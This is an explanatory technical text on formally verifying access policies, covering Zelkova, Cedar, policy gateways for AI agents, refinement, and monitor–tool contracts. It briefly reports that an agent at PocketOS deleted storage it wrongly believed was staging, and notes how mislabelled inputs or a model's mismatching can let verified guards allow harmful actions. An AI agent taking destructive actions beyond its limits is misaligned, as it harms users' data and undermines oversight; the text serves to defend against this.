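Amazon applied policy comparison on a much larger scale with Zelkova, which Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, described in 2018. An AWS policy consists of statements that allow or deny requests, and a deny always wins. Zelkova therefore translates a policy into

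(allow₁ ∨ allow₂ ∨ …) ∧ ¬(deny₁ ∨ deny₂ ∨ …).

Suppose policy X lets students read an exam and lets teaching assistants read both the exam and the answers. Policy Y lets everybody read everything in the course folder, except that students can't read the answers. Zelkova checks whether X implies Y, and it does, because Y allows every request that X allows. The reverse fails because Y also lets students read the class roster and lets strangers read the answers.

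Missing data can also cause trouble. AWS has an operator that checks a value only if the request contains it. In an example from Backes and colleagues, a rule uses this operator to restrict where messages come from. The rule appears to accept only one source, but it lets anybody send messages because the condition is true of any request that doesn't specify a source. Zelkova correctly reports that the rule allows public access. A text search for suspicious patterns could easily miss this, since a very similar rule with the ordinary operator is safe.

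Comparing patterns with wildcards can be extremely slow in the worst case, but 99% of a million randomly chosen questions took less than 160 milliseconds. AWS services were using Zelkova millions of times a day, for example to mark storage as public or not public. When Zelkova can't handle part of a policy or runs out of time, it returns "unknown". The 2018 version also didn't return an example of a request that caused a failure, which the researchers planned to add. (Their paper shows how easily a translation can go wrong by hand. One printed policy concerns reading exam files, while the formula printed for it concerns listing a folder of grades.)

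Analysing each policy separately isn't always enough. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user role called Ace that requests a photo belonging to another account. The photo's owner has granted access to Ace's account as a whole, and that account's administrator has granted access to Ace. AWS allows the request, even though the owner's policy doesn't mention Ace and, analysed alone, doesn't allow it. A model that required both policies to allow Ace would wrongly predict a refusal, so the researchers evaluate the owner's policy a second time with the account in place of Ace.

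Researchers tested their model on about 1,500 combinations of policies, comparing it with AWS's engine and with a program they had written from AWS's public documentation. The model and the engine agreed every time. The documentation had missed two edge cases, and AWS corrected it. Customers who had relied on the documentation would have misunderstood what their policies allowed in those cases, even though the engine was working as designed.

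### Proving and testing Cedar

Cedar is AWS's open-source language for access rules. It allows a request if at least one "permit" rule applies and no "forbid" rule does. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes how the developers wrote the main parts twice, once as a 1,673-line model in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and once as the 15,693-line production program in Rust.

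Cedar's developers proved, for example, that a forbid rule always overrides permit rules. They also proved that if Cedar's validator accepts a policy, evaluating it never causes a type error, such as treating a name as a number. This matters because Cedar ignores any rule that causes an error, so a faulty forbid rule can let through a request it was meant to block.

The proofs apply only to the model, so the developers run differential tests every day, giving millions of random policies and requests to both the model and the production program. They also test some properties of the production program directly. They could have generated the production program from the model, but they expected the generated code to be hard to debug and maintain.

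| Method | Bugs found | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs about the model | 4 | The validator could run forever on some inputs |
| Random tests of the program against the model | 10 | The two versions measured the length of text differently |
| Random tests of the program's own properties | 11 | The formatter dropped some comments |

The text-length bug was a semantic mismatch. The word "café" has four letters but takes five bytes in the most common encoding, so the effect of a limit on a name's length depends on whether "length" counts letters or bytes. The developers decided that the feature confused users more than it helped them and removed it before release. A formal model can also be the source of a disagreement. In some cases the model was wrong, such as when it rejected a valid way of writing an internet address.

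The two methods caught different errors. Random testing never found the input that made the validator run forever, because such inputs are extremely rare. The developers noticed the problem when they tried to prove that the validator always finishes. The paper lists nine bugs that the random tests missed. One was in the operator that tests whether somebody belongs to a group, which many access rules depend on. Two others were in the parser, which has no model in Lean. The test generator produced only well-formed policies, so the tests couldn't show how the parser handled malformed ones, the kind of input behind Apple's first entitlements flaw.

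### Cedar rules for agents

In March 2026, AWS made Cedar rules for agents generally available (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). The rules apply at a gateway between the agent and its tools. In June, AWS added checks for planted instructions and sensitive data to the same layer (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy*, 2026). The layer became available in AWS's cloud region for US government work in August (AWS, *Release notes for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*).

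The gateway blocks every call that no rule permits. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains how an administrator can write the rules in ordinary English:

1. A language model translates the description into Cedar.
2. The validator checks that the rules refer only to tools and arguments that exist.
3. A second program translates the rules into formulas and looks for logical errors, such as a rule that can never apply.
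4. If either check finds an error, the system uses it to guide a correction.

AWS gives the example of a refund rule that requires a customer to be in both the gold and platinum tiers. Nobody can be in both, so the rule permits nothing, and its author presumably meant "or". When an administrator attaches rules to a gateway, the analysis also compares them with each other. If one rule permits refunds under $100 for gold customers and another forbids them under $500, the second cancels the first.

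Policy comparison is useful when an edit has the opposite of its apparent effect. Suppose a rule gives a discount on orders of at least 50 items, except limited editions. Somebody adds a condition that limits the exception to limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. The rule is now longer and looks stricter, but it allows more, because an order of 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount. The analysis labels the new version "more permissive". According to *Cedar* (2024), the designers restricted the language so that its translation into logic would be sound and complete. The solver can therefore find every difference between two policies and reports only real ones.

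AWS reports that feedback from these checks makes the model's translations much more accurate, but it gives no figures. The checks can't catch a rule that is consistent but wrong. If the administrator writes "refunds under $50" and the model produces a limit of $500, the rule still passes because it refers to a real tool, permits some requests and refuses others. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes a different rule-based guard, makes the same point: "determinism is not the same as correctness".

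Cedar also keeps no record of earlier requests. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) notes that this limits rules that depend on the order of an agent's actions. A Cedar rule can limit one refund, but it can limit the day's total only if another program keeps the total and supplies it. *Tether* (2026) describes a policy engine that does keep such a record. Its users can prove that no sequence of actions, however long, leads to a forbidden state:

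for every sequence a₁, …, aₙ: ¬bad(state after a₁, …, aₙ).

The proof works by induction. It shows that the starting state is safe and that every action taken from a safe state leads to another safe state. A language model writes the proof and Lean checks it, so if the model makes a mistake, the user gets no proof rather than a false one.

### Turning written rules into code

In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (September 2026), Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy measured the errors a language model makes when it translates access rules. They took 372 English statements from an existing collection and had Claude write each one in Rego, another policy language. They compared a single prompt with a longer procedure that first extracts the parts of each statement and later checks the code. They also described four ways generated code can run but still be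 wrong.

| Failure | What the statement requires | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| Missing deny rule | Forbid an action | Refuses by default, but contains no rule that forbids the action |
| Missing condition | Allow access "for their team" | Allows access for every team |
| Subject too broad | Allow "the assigned nurse" | Allows any nurse |
| Missing default | Refuse everything else | Returns "undefined" for everything else |

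With the single prompt, five of the eight rules meant to deny something (62.5%) lacked a correct deny rule. Because the sample is so small, the 95% interval runs from about 24% to 91%. The effect of a missing deny rule also depends on how other software uses the result. If the only module refuses by default and allows nothing, the action is still blocked. The prohibition disappears if another rule allows the action, or if the program enforcing the policy looks only for an explicit "deny". Similarly, a missing default grants access only if the enforcing program treats "undefined" as permission. In both cases, the enforcing program may treat a missing answer differently from how the policy's author intended.

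Missing conditions are more clearly dangerous. The single prompt left out the ownership condition in three of five rules about people's own records, and the status condition in four of nine rules about things like pending orders. The longer procedure left out none of these conditions. Two of its checks are ordinary code that the model can't influence. One sends a rule back to the model with an explanation if the statement contains a phrase such as "their own records" but the rule never compares the record's owner with the user. The other is a similar check for words such as "pending".

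These checks are simple and worth copying, but they detect only missing conditions, and only for two kinds of phrase. They wouldn't detect a missing "during business hours", for example. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy write in one place that their checks also reduced deny-rule failures to zero, but their results show one failure in eight. For deny rules, they relied on an instruction in the prompt, which is weaker than a check on the finished code.

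In the study, the longer procedure produced correct rules for 50.3% of the statements, compared with 15.3% for the single prompt. Most of this difference arose because the single prompt produced code for only 77 statements, while the longer procedure did so for 206. On the 77 that both attempted, the longer procedure was correct for 90.9% and the single prompt for 74.0%. A rule counted as correct if its code ran, met a style guide and passed two kinds of automatic test. However, the longer procedure builds the tests from its own interpretation of the statement, then adjusts the inputs that should be allowed until they satisfy every condition in the generated rule, so a rule can count as correct even if it includes a condition that shouldn't be there.

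A solver could compare two formal versions of a rule and return a case where they disagree, such as a nurse who isn't assigned to the patient. If a trusted version already existed, nobody would need to generate another, so *MANTRA* (2026) compares two formal versions of the same written instructions. One describes how an agent's tools work, and the other is a set of checks on the agent's behaviour. Simply searching for a case that satisfies one version and not the other proved too coarse for sequences of calls, because the solver could break the second version in ways unrelated to the real disagreement. *MANTRA* uses a more targeted query that returns a conflicting sequence. This can expose a mistake in either version, but not one that both share.

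### Refinement

Comparing policies is a special case of a more general idea. An implementation *refines* a specification if every behaviour of the implementation is one that the specification permits. If Runs(I) is the set of runs that an implementation I can produce, and Runs(S) is the set that a specification S permits, then I refines S if

Runs(I) ⊆ Runs(S).

Suppose the specification for the `save_file` tool permits two outcomes. Either the tool writes the text to a path where no file exists, or it returns an error and changes nothing. A tool that overwrites a colleague's report does neither, so it doesn't refine the specification. A tool that rejects some unusual file names, or even every file name, does refine it, because the specification always permits an error. Refinement therefore rules out false allows but not false blocks, and a useful tool needs a separate requirement that it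 succeed in ordinary cases. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) treats enforcement the same way. An implementation may block operations that the approved policy permits, even though this prevents some useful work, but it needs fresh authorisation to allow operations that the policy doesn't permit.

A monitor can also have a specification, such as never forwarding a call that would replace an existing file unless the user has approved it. A monitor that receives only the path and the text can't tell which calls would replace a file, so it can satisfy the specification only by blocking every unapproved save. Trying to prove that the monitor satisfies its specification would have exposed this problem before anybody lost a report.

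Refinement lets developers prove a property once for a simple specification and then rely on it for a complicated program. If no run of the specification leaks a password, no run of the program does. The calendar assistant's condition about pairs of runs also carries over, because removing runs can't create a pair that violates it.

### Contracts between a monitor and a tool

When different teams write the monitor and the tool, neither team can prove much on its own. An *assume-guarantee contract* states the conditions a component relies on in its surroundings and what it guarantees when those conditions hold. Suppose the developers of `save_file` add an argument, `replace`, that controls whether the tool may overwrite an existing file.

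| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | The tool never replaces a file unless `replace` is true | It forwards a call with `replace` set to true only if the user has approved the replacement |
| Tool | The user has approved any call with `replace` set to true | It never replaces a file unless `replace` is true |

Write A for a component's assumption and G for its guarantee. The two contracts fit together if

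G_monitor ⇒ A_tool and G_tool ⇒ A_monitor.

Both conditions hold here as long as every call passes through the monitor, so no file gets replaced without approval. The monitor no longer has to check whether a file exists, because the tool can check when it writes. If the tool creates the file in a single step that fails when one already exists, no other program can interfere between the check and the write. The argument isn't circular because each component can meet its guarantee whatever the other does. If each guarantee depended on the other, the developers would need a more careful proof that neither component is the first to violate its guarantee.

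Writing contracts down also exposes assumptions that nobody has agreed to meet. For example, the QGIS server left confirmation to the host, but most of the hosts that Yao and colleagues examined did not guarantee confirmation by default. The theorem about what ShellPlan's commands can change also has the form of a contract, since it assumes that each utility behaves as specified.

A new version of a component can safely replace the old one if it assumes no more and guarantees no less. The refund tool that switches from cents to dollars fails this test because callers that still send amounts in cents don't meet its new assumption.

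The contract must also change when the tool does. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* proposes that each tool's description list its possible effects, so that an enforcement component can compare them with the policy before a call. If a tool starts sending data to an outside service, the list becomes wrong even if the tool's name and arguments stay the same. Listing effects the tool can't produce is safer than omitting ones it can, but it can block permitted work.

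### Whether the label matches the world

A proof relates symbols to other symbols. Suppose a company has proved that

allow(x) ⇒ env(x) ≠ "production"

for every deletion request x. The company actually wants to protect the storage that its customers are using. If live(x) means that request x would delete such storage, the company needs

allow(x) ⇒ ¬live(x).

This follows only if it is also true that

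live(x) ⇒ env(x) = "production".

No solver can establish that last statement from the rules, because it is a claim about particular computers and the people who use them. *Tether* has the same limit. Its users' proofs about leaks cover data labelled "Secret", but not a confidential document that nobody labelled.

The statement is least reliable when the agent supplies the environment's name. PocketOS's agent later explained that it had believed its deletion would affect only staging. If a rule had required an environment name in the request, the agent might well have written "staging", and even a perfectly verified policy engine would have allowed the call. The policy engine should instead look up the volume's environment in records that the agent can't change. Similarly, AWS's discount rules take a customer's tier from a login token that the model can't alter, and the size of the order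 from the model's call.

Some verified systems still rely on a language model when they check an action. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a guard called VeriGuard, which proves in advance that its policy code meets a specification. At each check, however, a language model matches the agent's data to the code's inputs. The proof covers only what the code does with those inputs, so if the model matches them incorrectly, correct code can allow an action it should block.

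People can test whether labels match the world, even though they can't prove it from the rules. A company could list every volume that its customer-facing systems used in the past month and look for any without the "production" label. This would find a test database that somebody had connected to the live website. It would not find an old backup that nobody has read but the company would need after a failure, so the company also has to ask the people who run its systems.

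"Destructive" needs a different test, because logs of normal use don't show whether a deletion can be undone. If a contract guarantees that a deletion can be undone for 48 hours, the company can create a disposable volume, delete it through the same interface the agent would use and try to restore it a day later.
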